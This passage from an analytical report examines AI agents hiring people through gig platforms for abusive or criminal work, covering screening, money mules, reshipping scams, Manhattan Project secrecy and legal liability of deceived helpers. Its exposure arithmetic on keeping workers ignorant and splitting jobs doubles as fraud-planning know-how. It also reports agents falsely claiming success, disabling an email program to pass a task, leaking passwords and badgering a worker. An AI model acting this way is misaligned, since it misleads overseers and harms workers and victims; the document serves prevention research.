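A bigger problem is that the six classes add up to 35 abusive postings, while the rules supposedly caught 51. The paper does not explain the other 16. If 35 is right, at least 17 of the 52 flagged postings, or about a third, were false alarms. The rule for many places at low pay, which could also describe an honest survey, accounts for at least some of the gap. It caught 34 postings labelled abusive, but at most 30 of the 35 in the class counts offered more than one place.

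Even if the paper's count is correct, one false alarm among 252 harmless postings is too little data to estimate the rate precisely. The observed rate is about 0.4 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2 per cent. On a site with 100,000 honest postings, the first rate would produce about 400 false alarms and the second 2,000. If a person reviews each flagged posting, an honest client loses some time, whereas automatic deletion could leave the client's job undone. A fair test would use new postings, labelled by people who had never seen the rules.

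### Abusive jobs before AI agents

Freelance sites carried jobs like these long before agents could post them. *Dirty Jobs*, a 2011 paper by Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues, examined 842,199 jobs posted on Freelancer.com over seven years. It classed 29.2 per cent of a random sample of 2,000 as "dirty", meaning the work helped somebody abuse a web service. At RentAHuman the share was between 12 and 17 per cent, depending on which count of abusive postings is right.

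The largest group of dirty jobs, about 16 per cent of the Freelancer sample, was search-engine optimisation, such as writing articles or placing links to push a website up the results. Much of that is legal, so RentAHuman was not necessarily the cleaner site. The older study does show that AI did not create the demand for this kind of labour, but software can now write the posting, choose the worker and check the result.

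Automated screening also has precedents. Motoyama and colleagues trained software on examples of each kind of dirty job, then used it to classify jobs across the whole site. A related project at UC San Diego applied topic modelling, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, to about 355,000 documents from Freelancer. The researchers judged it an effective and largely automated way to monitor abuse. RentAHuman opened fifteen years later, apparently without any automated screening.

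It is uncertain whether policing reduced abuse on Freelancer. Demand for accounts on other websites fell during 2010, and Motoyama and colleagues suspect that Freelancer had become stricter, partly because it cancelled one of their test postings, but they could not confirm this.

A rule that works well on one site may work badly on another. All 18 RentAHuman postings that mentioned payment or contact outside the platform were labelled abusive. On Freelancer, a rule against such mentions would have flagged many ordinary bidders who gave an email address only to agree a price privately and avoid the site's fee. According to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, the freelance site Upwork forbids such dealings before a contract begins and may permanently suspend a worker who breaks the rule, even if a client asked them to. The ban protects Upwork's income, but it also keeps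 a record of what the client asked for.

### Linking the accounts of money mules

Banks have more practice than labour platforms at recognising links between helpers who do not know one another. A money mule may know only that he received a payment and forwarded it, but his bank can see whether other customers forwarded money to the same recipient.

A single bank still misses most of the connections. Suppose an operation uses 30 mule accounts, three at each of ten banks. These accounts form 435 possible pairs, but each bank can compare only the three pairs among its own customers. Working separately, the ten banks can compare 30 pairs, or 7 per cent. If they share what they know, they can compare all 435.

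The European Money Mule Action (EMMA) is an attempt to do this. Europol, the EU's police agency, started it in 2016 with the European Banking Federation and Eurojust, which coordinates prosecutors. Banks report suspicious transactions to the police during a campaign of several months. Cryptocurrency exchanges, money transfer businesses, online travel companies and identity-checking firms also took part in 2023, according to OCCRP's *Global Operation Targets Money Mules*. The figures below come from the European Banking Federation for 2021 and from Europol's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1 013 money mules* for 2023.

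| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and financial institutions | About 400 | 2,822 |
| Fraudulent transactions reported | 7,000 | 10,736 |
| Mules identified | 18,351 | 10,759 |
| Recruiters identified | 324 | 474 |
| People arrested | 1,803 | 1,013 |

Campaigns with more banks do not always produce better results. Seven times as many institutions took part in 2023 as in 2021, but the police identified far fewer mules. In 2022, with about 1,800 institutions, the banks and police found only 4,089 fraudulent transactions (European Banking Federation, 2022). These totals depend on how long each campaign lasted and what investigators were looking for, as well as on how much fraud there was.

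The number of recruiters is more interesting because a recruiter connects mules who are otherwise unconnected. In 2021 the police identified one recruiter for every 57 mules, and in 2023 one for every 23. We would expect this change if sharing information helped the police trace mules back to their recruiters, but the totals do not separate recruiters found through linked accounts from those named by arrested mules.

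A few organisers can use many helpers. In April 2025, Eurojust (2025) announced that Romanian, French and British authorities had taken down a group that recruited hundreds of mules to launder the proceeds of fake business emails. The authorities arrested seven suspects in the United Kingdom and took measures against 13 in Romania.

If an AI does the recruiting, investigators may find no human organiser behind the linked accounts. Linking them would still be worthwhile, because banks could freeze them all together while some still held money.

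### Pooling workers' reports

A labour platform can combine weak reports in the same way. In the earlier example, 3 per cent of deceived workers noticed something and reported it. Suppose a platform has 1,000 clients with 100 workers each. Ten of the clients are running illegal schemes. The other 990 are honest, but one in a thousand of their workers reports them by mistake.

| When the platform investigates a client | Dishonest clients investigated (of 10) | Honest clients investigated (of 990) |
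|---|---|---|
| After one report | 9 or 10 | About 94 |
| After two reports from different workers | About 8 | About 5 |

Waiting for a second report spares nearly all the honest clients and misses only one or two more of the dishonest ones. Workers don't need to be certain or to know about one another. The advantage disappears in small operations. With ten workers, the chance of two or more reports is only about 3 per cent, so a platform that waits for a second report will usually not receive one. Platforms should give weight to a serious allegation even if only one person makes it.

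The calculation also assumes that mistaken reports are independent. An honest client may get several at once for one badly worded task, and a competitor could organise false ones. If platforms shared their reports, as banks do in EMMA, a mistake on one site could lock a client out of all of them, so clients would need a way to appeal.

Workers can report a task only if they have somewhere to report it. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* gives them a reporting link on each task, and Amazon may suspend or close the account of a client who breaks the rules. But Mechanical Turk closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, so new clients must use another site. Newer marketplaces also have written rules. AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn Content & Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers another site for small tasks, forbids fraud, impersonation, credential theft and money laundering. The ban's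 effect depends on whether anyone checks the postings or reads the complaints.

### Telling workers that the client is software

iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) reports 779 postings on RentAHuman, of which 676 were labelled "human", 72 "AI" and 31 "other". In February, no postings were labelled "AI". Clients choose these labels, and nobody outside the company can check them. The change may mean that more agents are hiring, or only that more clients are filling in the form honestly.

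Mehta and Deshkumar recommend accurate labels and also suggest showing workers which channel a posting came through. Showing the channel is easier to enforce, because RentAHuman's servers, not clients, assign it. But it would be less informative, since a person can also use a programmatic channel.

Disclosing that a client is an AI would probably do little to make workers on RentAHuman suspicious, since they already expect to work for software. A label may still help by warning a worker that perhaps no person has read his instructions. He might then question a strange request that he would otherwise have assumed came from a client who knew what he was doing.

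An accurate label may lead some workers to avoid honest clients. In February, programmatic postings received 4.8 applications per hundred views, compared with 5.5 for website postings, even though workers saw no accurate label. The gap might widen if they did.

### Checking who the client is

RentAHuman's terms hold the client, a person or a company, responsible for what the client's AI agent does, according to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains pour agir dans le monde*. This rule helps a victim or the police little unless they can find the client.

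The platform's early checks focused mainly on workers and were weak. In Hindustan Times' *I applied to work for an AI*, a journalist who signed up in February found that workers could buy "verified" status for $9.99 a month, which also moved them up the listings. Mehta and Deshkumar saw a "certified" badge on several of the abusive postings. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, the site's home page in late 2026, tells clients to check a worker's verification before hiring and to review proof of the work before paying. It mentions no check on clients, though a home page might not describe one.

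Payment has changed more clearly. In February, workers needed a cryptocurrency wallet to be paid. By September, Clubic reports, they could withdraw their pay through the payment company Stripe's Connect service. This is more convenient for honest workers, and it gives a second company records of who received money.

Freelancer's history suggests what an identity check can do. Freelancer required only a working email address. In 2008 the classifieds site Craigslist began to require a phone number for some advertisements, and demand for phone-verified Craigslist accounts on Freelancer rose sharply. The price reached about $4 an account by the end of that year and was mostly between $2 and $3 in 2010, while phone-verified Gmail accounts sold for around 25 cents. Motoyama and colleagues conclude that the check made abuse of Craigslist very expensive. The check did not stop the abuse, and it gave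 helpers more work by creating a market for verified accounts. RentAHuman's eight credential-fraud postings are part of the same trade.

Some firms now sell stronger checks. Sumsub (2026), an identity-verification company, claims its system ties an AI agent to a verified person and can require that person to appear on camera before the agent does anything sensitive. Sumsub wrote this description of its own product for businesses that control their own agents, not for marketplaces that receive strangers' agents.

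Since August 2026, an AI agent has been able to post a job on Upwork, find candidates and draft an offer. In its announcement, Upwork (2026) quotes a customer who says he has to confirm every action that changes anything. Confirmation is a good defence against an agent that exceeds its instructions, because the user would see the offer before anyone received it, but it does not stop a user who intends to commit a crime, because he will approve the offer. Verifying the user's identity may deter a criminal, who would be leaving his name, but it would not stop an honest user's agent from hiring someone without his knowledge.

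Both measures slow down honest clients, and an identity check also takes away some of their privacy and shuts out people who lack the right documents. These burdens are hard to justify for a $25 errand. Mehta and Deshkumar propose requiring human approval only above certain thresholds, based on the number of places for workers, the price and the type of task. A platform could apply identity checks in the same way, so that a client who wants 500 people would have to prove their identity, but a client who wants one parcel collected would not.

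## What ignorance costs in reliability

A deceived worker can spoil a job without suspecting anything. Suppose a courier has to collect a parcel and finds nobody at home. He doesn't know whether the collection can wait until tomorrow or whether the address was wrong. A knowing accomplice, who understands what the parcel is for, could often work out what to do. The courier can only guess, give up or ask for new instructions, and if he is paid either way, he may not care much about the outcome.

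A worker's ignorance hardly reduces reliability while the instructions are right and nothing unexpected happens. Couriers, for example, deliver parcels every day without knowing what is in them. But when an instruction contains a mistake, a worker who doesn't know the purpose of the job has nothing to check it against. He will also struggle to decide which of two conflicting instructions matters more.

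### Each failure needs another hire

If workers complete a share *c* of tasks as specified, and the operation hires somebody new after every failure, it needs an average of 1/*c* hires per task. Suppose each hire also has a chance *p* of causing a discovery, whether or not he does the job properly. The chance of getting one task done without a discovery is then

c(1 − p) / (1 − (1 − c)(1 − p)).

When *p* is small, the risk per task is about *p*/*c*, so halving the completion rate roughly doubles the risk. The table applies the formula to an operation with ten tasks, using the invented 0.9 per cent chance of discovery per worker from the earlier example.

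| Completion rate | Average number of hires for ten tasks | Chance of at least one discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 9% |
| 90% | 11 | 10% |
| 50% | 20 | 16% |
| 25% | 40 | 30% |

Deceived workers can be a safer choice than accomplices even if they often fail to complete the job. In the first comparison of the two kinds of helper, an accomplice added 0.02 to exposure and a deceived worker added 0.005. If the accomplice always succeeds, deceived workers would have to fail three times in four before replacing them created as much exposure. That threshold is lower if failures attract attention. A parcel that reaches a stranger, or a worker who argues about his fee, may be more likely to lead to discovery than a job that goes well.

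Splitting a job among several people makes the problem worse, because they all have to get it right. Suppose an operation divides one accomplice's job into five steps and gives each to a different worker. If each worker succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the whole job succeeds 59 per cent of the time. If each succeeds 70 per cent of the time, that falls to 17 per cent.

### The calculating group at Los Alamos

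The Manhattan Project kept most of the workers who built the first atomic bombs ignorant of what they were making. At its Los Alamos laboratory, one group ran calculations on IBM punched-card machines. The Army had picked many of the group's members for their engineering ability but told them nothing about what the numbers meant. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that the group had finished three problems in nine months when he took over. He got permission to explain the purpose of the work to them, and they then finished nine problems in three months.

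By his account, they began to improve the methods themselves and worked at night without supervision. Near the end of the war they had to finish one urgent calculation in about a month. When Feynman returned from three days away, he found several differently coloured decks of cards going through the machines. He objected that they were supposed to be working on only one problem, and they told him to get out.

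The operators were still working on only one calculation. Until then, the group had gone back and repeated the work after a mistake. But the operators had noticed that a wrong number affected only its neighbours at first and spread a little further with each cycle, so they could rerun just the ten or so cards around the mistake. This was faster than running the full deck of fifty and let them catch up with the main calculation. People who saw the cards only as holes to punch would have been much less likely to think of this.

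Telling the operators what their work was for probably raised output less than Feynman's figures imply. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) reports a rise from less than one calculation a month to twelve in the four months from April to July 1945. Much of this rise came from using idle machines to run up to three problems at once, which could at most triple output, while Feynman's figures imply a ninefold rise. But Archer credits the operators with finding ways to make the machines more efficient, so some of the benefit of running problems together may have come from telling them.

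The group's supervision had changed too. Feynman says his predecessor, Stanley Frankel, had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he wasn't supervising anybody. Better machines don't explain the jump in April, because the group had been using them since November. The same lecture might have achieved less elsewhere, because many of the operators came from a detachment with the highest average score of any unit on the Army's general classification test.

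Ignorance seems to have reduced reliability much less when Los Alamos divided the work into very small steps. Before the IBM machines arrived, Feynman's colleagues tested the procedure on a room of women with desk calculators. One woman only multiplied, another only added, and another only cubed the number on each card and passed it on, which she could do without knowing what the number measured. Feynman says this was far faster than having each person do every step. In a later race, according to Archer, the human calculators kept up with the machines for a couple of days before tiring.

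### The operators at Oak Ridge

The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the kind of uranium that could fuel a bomb. It had 1,152 separating machines, called calutrons, according to the National Archives' *The Calutron Girls*. General Kenneth Nichols, the project's district engineer, had feared that the plant might need hundreds or even thousands of people with doctorates. Instead, the company that ran it trained young women, many of them straight out of high school, to adjust the dials. Nichols recalled that one cover story for employees was that they were making a gasoline catalyst to extend the range of bombers.

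In ANS Nuclear Cafe's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025), Nichols describes telling the physicist Ernest Lawrence that the women were producing more than Lawrence's own scientists. Lawrence replied that his people weren't trying. Nichols told him to make them try, and the women still produced more. Nichols thought they did better because they had been "trained like soldiers", whereas the scientists couldn't resist investigating every small movement of the dials. The US Department of Energy adds that the women simply alerted a supervisor when something went wrong.

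Theodore Rockwell, an engineer on the project, recalls something similar in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Operating Oak Ridge's "Calutrons"* (2007). He says that a scientist would sometimes try to improve the settings but make the machine run worse, until the operator took over again.

The contest is good evidence that people can do demanding work very well without knowing what it is for, though it didn't isolate the effect of knowing the purpose, because the scientists also had different training and habits. The operators had a clear measure of success in front of them and supervisors to call. Lawrence's team had run each new unit first, until they found out how to operate it. The operators also believed, correctly, that the work would help win the war, although the story about the catalyst was false.

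Secrecy worked much less well elsewhere at Oak Ridge. Staff had to measure how much of the useful uranium a sample contained, and Feynman says they never got it right from the written instructions from Los Alamos. When the physicist Emilio Segrè went to see why, he found workers moving a tank of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought the plant would never hold that much. It didn't know that water slows neutrons, which lets a far smaller amount in solution start a deadly reaction.

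Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain the danger. An officer wanted him to tell the staff only what to do, without saying how neutrons work. Feynman replied that people could not obey rules unless they understood the reasons for them, and a colonel let him explain the physics. The plant's engineers then set up groups to make their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

Ignorance therefore did little harm at the dials, where trainers could specify the right response in advance and a supervisor was close by. It was dangerous in the storage rooms, where safety depended on noticing things the instructions didn't mention. Many errands for an AI operation are usually like the work at the dials, but they can change without warning. Loletha Hall, for example, was on a routine trip to collect a package when she met a frightened man with a gun.

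An illegal operation has less to gain than Los Alamos had from telling workers what their work is for, because doing so improves reliability only among those willing to continue. Feynman's group worked harder because they approved of what they learned, but a courier who learns that he is helping to rob pensioners may quit.

### Reshipping workers

Some of the best records of deceived workers come from reshipping scams. Criminals buy goods with stolen card details and have the shop send them to someone who thinks he works for a delivery company. He repacks the goods and posts them on, usually abroad. Hao, Borgolte and colleagues (2015), in *Drops for Stuff*, worked with the FBI and US postal inspectors and analysed records from seven websites that ran such schemes between 2010 and 2015.

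The websites' operators usually stopped using a worker about 30 days after his first parcel. In that time, workers handled an average of 5 parcels at one site and 15 at another, though a few people forwarded more than 50. The largest site recorded 5,996 parcels and 881 workers in nine months, or about seven parcels per worker, and took on more than three people a day on average.

Hao and colleagues concluded that the operators abandoned workers just before their first payday, so the short careers do not mean that the workers were unreliable. One worker asked about his pay two days after signing up and again on day 30, when the operator assured him that it would arrive, and he kept sending parcels. On day 35 he was told to post everything he still had, and on day 36 nobody answered him. The researchers found no sign in the messages that any worker had ever received his wages.

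At the site where workers handled five parcels on average, the operator promised them $2,500 a month. Hao and colleagues' estimates imply that a parcel there was worth about $940. The operator charged other criminals up to half the value of the goods for the use of a worker, so an average worker's five parcels would have earned the operator at most about $2,350, less than one month's promised wage.

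The operators saved money by cheating workers, but they constantly had to look for replacements and left hundreds of people with a grievance. At the invented 0.9 per cent chance used above, at least one discovery among 881 workers would be almost certain. Discovery doesn't always end an operation, though, especially when the people behind it are abroad. The largest site was still running when the researchers wrote their paper, although they already had its records and federal investigators were interested in it.

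The researchers didn't measure a completion rate, but the sites' rules show that failures were common enough to need a policy. If a worker kept the goods, the operator might offer the customer free shipping on the next parcel or compensation of up to 15 per cent of the item's value. If the authorities intercepted the parcel, the customer got nothing. Some customers paid extra for exclusive use of a worker, which presumably made a loss less likely. Workers also became suspicious when post office clerks asked where their shipping labels had come from.

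Replacing the workers did not hide the rest of the scheme. At the three sites with suitable records, at least 85 per cent of the parcels went to Moscow and its surroundings. Hao and colleagues suggest that shipping companies look for repeated destinations and single accounts that pay for labels used by many senders.

### Why money mules are the bottleneck

Reliable helpers may be the scarcest thing a fraud needs. Florêncio and Herley (2010), in *Phishing and Money Mules*, argue that the bottleneck in online bank fraud is recruiting mules rather than stealing passwords. US rules protect consumers against unauthorised transfers, and banks can reverse many payments once a customer complains. A thief therefore needs someone to receive a reversible payment and send the money on in a form the bank cannot reverse.

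Suppose a thief moves $100 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $10 and forwards $90. When the victim complains, his bank restores the $100 and takes it back from the mule. The mule is now $90 worse off and the thief is $90 better off, so in effect the thief has robbed the mule. If the mule cannot repay the money, his own bank loses it.

Mules are also hard to manage. Sending a large sum through one account makes use of the account before the bank closes it, but it may tempt the mule to keep the money, as with the accomplice and the €12,000 described earlier, and it makes the pattern easier for the bank to see. When a mule asks to send money irreversibly, his bank takes a risk much like a lender's, so it has good reason to ask the banks that sent him money whether those payments were genuine. Florêncio and Herley point out that this check can greatly shorten how long a mule is useful.

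Their main evidence for a shortage is that stolen bank logins sold for about 5 per cent or less of the money in the accounts. If emptying an account were easy, nobody would sell access to it so cheaply. But the low price may also reflect distrust, as the same researchers' earlier work suggests. Sellers in criminal markets often cheat their customers, and buyers who expect this will pay less even for a genuine login. The reshipping records are more direct evidence of a shortage, because they show that criminals gave up as much as half the value of their goods to use somebody else's workers.

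According to *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012), the journalist Brian Krebs objected to part of the argument because he thought the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which lack the protection consumers have. If he was right, mules bear less of the loss than Florêncio and Herley claim. But a thief who robs a business still needs somebody to forward the money, so mules would remain the bottleneck. In a later paper, *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley again argue that emptying the account is the hard part.

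Prevention does the most good when it targets the bottleneck. Suppose criminals have 1,000 stolen logins but only enough mules to empty 50 accounts. They can still empty 50 if better passwords reduce the number of logins to 800, but only 40 if banks and police reduce the number of mules by a fifth. Florêncio and Herley claim that making mules harder to recruit is the only effective way to reduce online fraud. That claim is more than fifteen years old, and it fits stolen bank logins better than frauds in which victims hand over cash or cryptocurrency themselves.

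Some criminals turn to accomplices when deceived mules are hard to find. SecurityWeek, which describes mules as the bottleneck of fraud, reported that some fraudsters' accomplices flew to the United States on temporary visas and opened accounts to receive stolen money. These fraudsters accepted a greater risk of betrayal to get helpers they could direct.

AI may ease this bottleneck, since much of recruiting and managing people is sending messages. One reshipping site's records contained 11,596 messages from one year, and software could write most messages of that kind. But AI cannot make a bank release the money or stop a mule from keeping it.

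### How AI has performed as an employer

Early attempts by AI agents to employ people went badly, even when the jobs were legal. In February 2026 the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered his services on RentAHuman for two days. Ars Technica republished his account as *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, no agent contacted him, although he asked for only $5 an hour. He applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it, but never heard back.

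An agent called Adi then offered Rogers $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic. The delivery turned out to include marketing material for an AI start-up. Rogers felt "a bit hoodwinked", according to Futurism's *Boss Moves*, and ignored a follow-up message. The agent sent ten more within 24 hours, sometimes half an hour apart, and also wrote to his work email address. Close supervision had helped at Oak Ridge, where supervisors could see whether the work was going well. Adi couldn't, and kept asking whether the flowers had arrived when Rogers hadn't delivered them and no longer wanted to.

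His last job was to put up flyers for 50 cents each. His contact changed the meeting place while he was in a taxi on the way to collect them. When he arrived, the flyers weren't ready and he was told to come back in the afternoon. He earned nothing over the two days.

One reporter's experience on a newly opened site is a small sample, though it fits the February data, in which workers had filled very few of the places on offer. It is still useful because the employer caused most of the failures. The flyers didn't exist, for example, so a knowing accomplice couldn't have put them up either. The flower errand is closer to the problem of deception, because Rogers lost interest once he understood that it was an advertisement, even though it involved no crime.

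In March, content creator Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez released a lobster into the sea and filmed it on the ocean floor for a client calling itself Klawfman. He knew what the job was for and did it with some enthusiasm, but Futurism's *Liberation Day* reports that he complained of having worked for two days without pay. The people behind Klawfman said that they had sent the $270 but that something might have gone wrong on the site. Even a completed job can leave an employer with an angry worker. Because people helped run the project, it shows little about what an agent could manage alone.

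The mathematician Hannah Fry tested an agent with wider powers in a video that Status-Q's *Hannah Fry tries an AI agent* (2026) dates to May. She and two colleagues built the agent with OpenClaw, a free tool for making agents, and gave it a real credit card. The agent, which named itself Cass, could handle some office work. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly* reports that it found the right contact for reporting a pothole in Greenwich and wrote to the council and to Fry's member of parliament. But Claw Times reports that it ran up more than $100 in AI model charges while failing to buy paperclips.

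Cass also posted every password and access key it had on a public website, according to Claw Times. The article presents the experiment as a lesson in social engineering (tricking someone into giving up information), so a person may have talked Cass into it. Claw Times is not a strong source, but Gadget Review also reports that the agent leaked passwords.

For an AI operation, a leak of this kind would matter more than a mistake by a courier. In the earlier example, ten deceived workers together added 0.05 to exposure. An agent that holds the records of the whole scheme and has a 5 per cent chance of publishing them adds as much on its own. Keeping workers ignorant therefore gains an operation little if the agent that manages them does not reliably keep those records secret.

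An agent may also be wrong about whether a job is finished. *Agents of Chaos* describes tests in which AI agents often reported success when they had not done what was asked. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program instead and did not properly check that the confidential information was gone. These failures were in the agents' own work, not in their supervision of people, but an agent that misjudges its own results may also accept a bad job from a worker or send someone to repeat a good one. A completion rate calculated from such an agent's records could be much too high or too low.

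These cases date from early 2026 or involve simple set-ups, and agents are improving quickly. Better agents will probably send fewer pointless messages and have the flyers ready. They could also answer a courier's questions within seconds, which would make more errands resemble the supervised work at Oak Ridge. But the courier still wouldn't know when to ask, just as the staff who moved the uranium solution didn't. And to explain what to do in an unexpected situation, the agent would have to tell him something about the job, in a message he could keep.

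## How the law treats helpers who knew, suspected or were deceived

Most serious offences require a guilty state of mind as well as a prohibited act, so a court has to decide what the helper knew. An operation that explains a job to a courier so that he can do it properly may therefore give him the knowledge that makes him guilty of a crime. What he knew can also determine whether anyone else is responsible for what he did.

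### Knowing the essential facts

In *Johnson v Youden* (1950), an English court held that a helper must know the facts that make an act criminal but need not know that it is against the law. A builder had sold a house for more than the legal maximum, and three solicitors were charged with helping him. Two of them were not guilty because they did not know about the extra payment. The third learned of it before the sale went through and was guilty, even though he thought the payment was lawful.

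An accomplice doesn't have to know every detail of the plan either. Krook notes that the House of Lords later approved this rule in *Maxwell* (1978). Maxwell had guided a car of terrorists to a pub in Northern Ireland without knowing whether they would use a bomb or guns. He was guilty because he knew they intended a crime of that kind. Keeping the details from an accomplice may therefore limit what he can reveal, but it doesn't clear him of guilt.

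In England, under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person who does something capable of assisting a crime, and intends to assist it, commits an offence even if nobody carries out the crime. Krook is therefore out of date on English law in writing that someone who helps a bank robber goes free if the robber changes his mind, unless the helper had encouraged him.

### Innocent agents

An innocent agent is someone who carries out the act of a crime without the guilty knowledge the crime requires. Courts instead hold whoever directed him responsible, as if that person had done the act himself. Krook's oldest example is *Saunders and Archer*, from the 1570s. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she ate part of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murdering the child, but his wife was not, because she knew nothing about the poison.

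A mistaken belief can have the same effect. In the 1970s case *Cogan and Leak*, Leak persuaded a drunken friend, Cogan, to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent. A jury convicted both men. The Court of Appeal upheld Leak's conviction but cleared Cogan because he may have believed that she consented. Krook is mistaken in saying that Cogan was not charged.

A US federal statute has much the same effect. Anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a federal crime if he did it himself can be punished as if he had done it.

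Many deceived workers never do anything criminal, so they are not innocent agents in this strict sense. In *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*, Krook imagines an AI asking someone to hire a van that terrorists later use. Hiring a van is legal, so the worker has committed no criminal act that a court could attribute to someone else. He is in the same position as the company that owns the van. A money mule who unknowingly forwards stolen money is closer to an innocent agent, because forwarding it would be a crime if he knew where it came from.

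### Wilful blindness

The leading US case on wilful blindness is *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), in which a Hong Kong company copied a rival's deep fryer, using a model sold abroad that carried no US patent marks. The company asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying, and he found no problem. The Supreme Court held that the company could not rely on its ignorance. Although this was a civil case, the Court drew its test from criminal law. To be wilfully blind, a person must believe that a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so carelessness or even recklessness is not enough.

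English courts treat deliberate ignorance mainly as evidence of knowledge. In *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange* (1986), the House of Lords said that a court may infer that a defendant knew the truth if he deliberately ignored the obvious, or if he asked no questions because he suspected the truth and did not want it confirmed.

English and US law differ more on money mules. The main English money-laundering offences require only suspicion, which the Court of Appeal defined in *Da Silva* (2006) as thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility that the relevant facts exist. The main US federal offence requires knowledge that the money came from some crime, though wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge.

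| What a mule thought about the money | England | US federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Had no suspicion | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Saw a real possibility that it was criminal | Can be guilty | Normally not guilty |
| Thought it very probably criminal and avoided finding out | Can be guilty | Can be guilty |
| Knew it was criminal | Guilty | Guilty |

A money mule who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the money is stolen can be guilty in England, although the same suspicion would probably not be enough in the United States. English law therefore gives him a stronger reason to stop, but also more to fear if he has already gone ahead.

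### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

A worker who claims he was deceived has to explain why he believed the story, often after the people who told it have disappeared. On 13 February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, half-brother of North Korea's leader, at a Kuala Lumpur airport terminal. He died within two hours. Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, said they thought it was a prank for a hidden-camera show. Prosecutors said that four North Korean men had recruited and trained them, but the men had left Malaysia that morning. The women were the only suspects in custody, and they faced the death penalty.

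In August 2018 Judge Azmi Ariffin had to decide whether the prosecution's evidence was strong enough for the trial to continue. Stubley (2018), in *Kim Jong-nam murder*, reports that the judge doubted the prank story because there was no hidden crew and nobody had tried to let Kim in on the joke. He inferred that the women intended to kill Kim because they had targeted his eyes, where the poison would enter faster.

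The women's behaviour after the attack also counted against them. Ng's *Judge Finds Conspiracy to Kill Kim With VX, Women to Testify* (2018) reports that they had hurried to separate toilets, and that the judge thought they looked tense before washing their hands and relaxed afterwards. Bernama's *Kim Jong-nam murder* (2018) reports that he also asked why they had gone to a different floor to wash. He concluded that there was enough evidence of a "well-planned conspiracy" and that the women had to explain their conduct.

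Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The absence of a camera crew suggests there was no show, but not that the women knew this, since people who expect hidden cameras don't expect to see them. Prosecutors said the men had trained the women by having them accost strangers in a similar way. These rehearsals could have prepared the women for a murder, but could also have made the prank story more believable. The women's hurry to wash their hands is better evidence because it suggests they knew the liquid was dangerous, although people also hurry to wash off something merely unpleasant.

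The court never ruled on the prank story. On 11 March 2019 prosecutors withdrew the charge against Aisyah, and she went home after about two years in custody. DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2019) reports that the prosecutor gave no reason and that her release was not an acquittal. The evidence against her was weaker than the video evidence against Huong, but diplomacy also played a part. The Lowy Institute quotes a letter in which Malaysia's attorney general told Indonesia that he had considered "the good relations" between the countries.

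Prosecutors refused to release Huong on the same terms, and Vietnam's government then pressed Malaysia, according to DW's *Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2019). On 1 April she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of causing injury by dangerous means. BenarNews' *Murder Charge Dropped for Second Defendant in Killing of Kim Jong Nam* (2019) reports that she was sentenced to three years and four months from the date of her arrest. With the usual remission, that meant release in early May. Her lawyers still maintained that she had not known what the liquid was. Her plea does little to show whether that was true, because even a deceived person would have good reason to accept a few more weeks in prison rather than face a trial that could end in a death sentence.

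A worker whom an AI hires through a platform may have better evidence than these two women, who knew the four men only by code names. Messages describing the job as a prank would show what the worker had been told, though not whether he believed it, and any obvious warning signs in them could count against him. But he might face the same pressure as the women. Krook points out that if investigators cannot identify the user, the worker may be the only person they can find, which gives them a strong incentive to hold him responsible.

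### A crime with no guilty person

Under the doctrine of innocent agency, the law attributes a deceived worker's act to the guilty person who used him. Krook argues that an AI operation may have no such person. Prosecutors cannot charge an AI, which is not a person in law and cannot have a guilty mind. The workers lack intent if the AI deceived them. The user may have asked only for something lawful, and the developer may not have foreseen the crime.

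None of this helps a worker who knew. A court can convict a helper even when it cannot convict whoever directed or encouraged him. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail took a crossbow to Windsor Castle to kill the Queen, after a chatbot encouraged him. Krook thinks a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* adds that, according to the judge, Chail had intended to kill before those conversations. He received a nine-year sentence even though the chatbot had no legal responsibility.

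To measure the gap, Krook considers four actors in five scenarios, which makes 20 combinations. He counts one in which the actor is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the actor is not liable. These are his verdicts on each:

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks the law unasked | No | No | No | Depends |
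| The user orders a crime | Yes | No | Possibly | Depends |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends |
| A group of users gives the orders | Depends | No | Unlikely | Depends |
| Many agents direct one another | Depends | No | Very unlikely | Depends |

This gives one "yes", eight verdicts of "depends" or "possibly", eight of "no", two of "unlikely" and one of "very unlikely". Krook's totals match this count only if the "unlikely" verdicts are treated as conditional and the "very unlikely" one as "no". He does not explain this choice.

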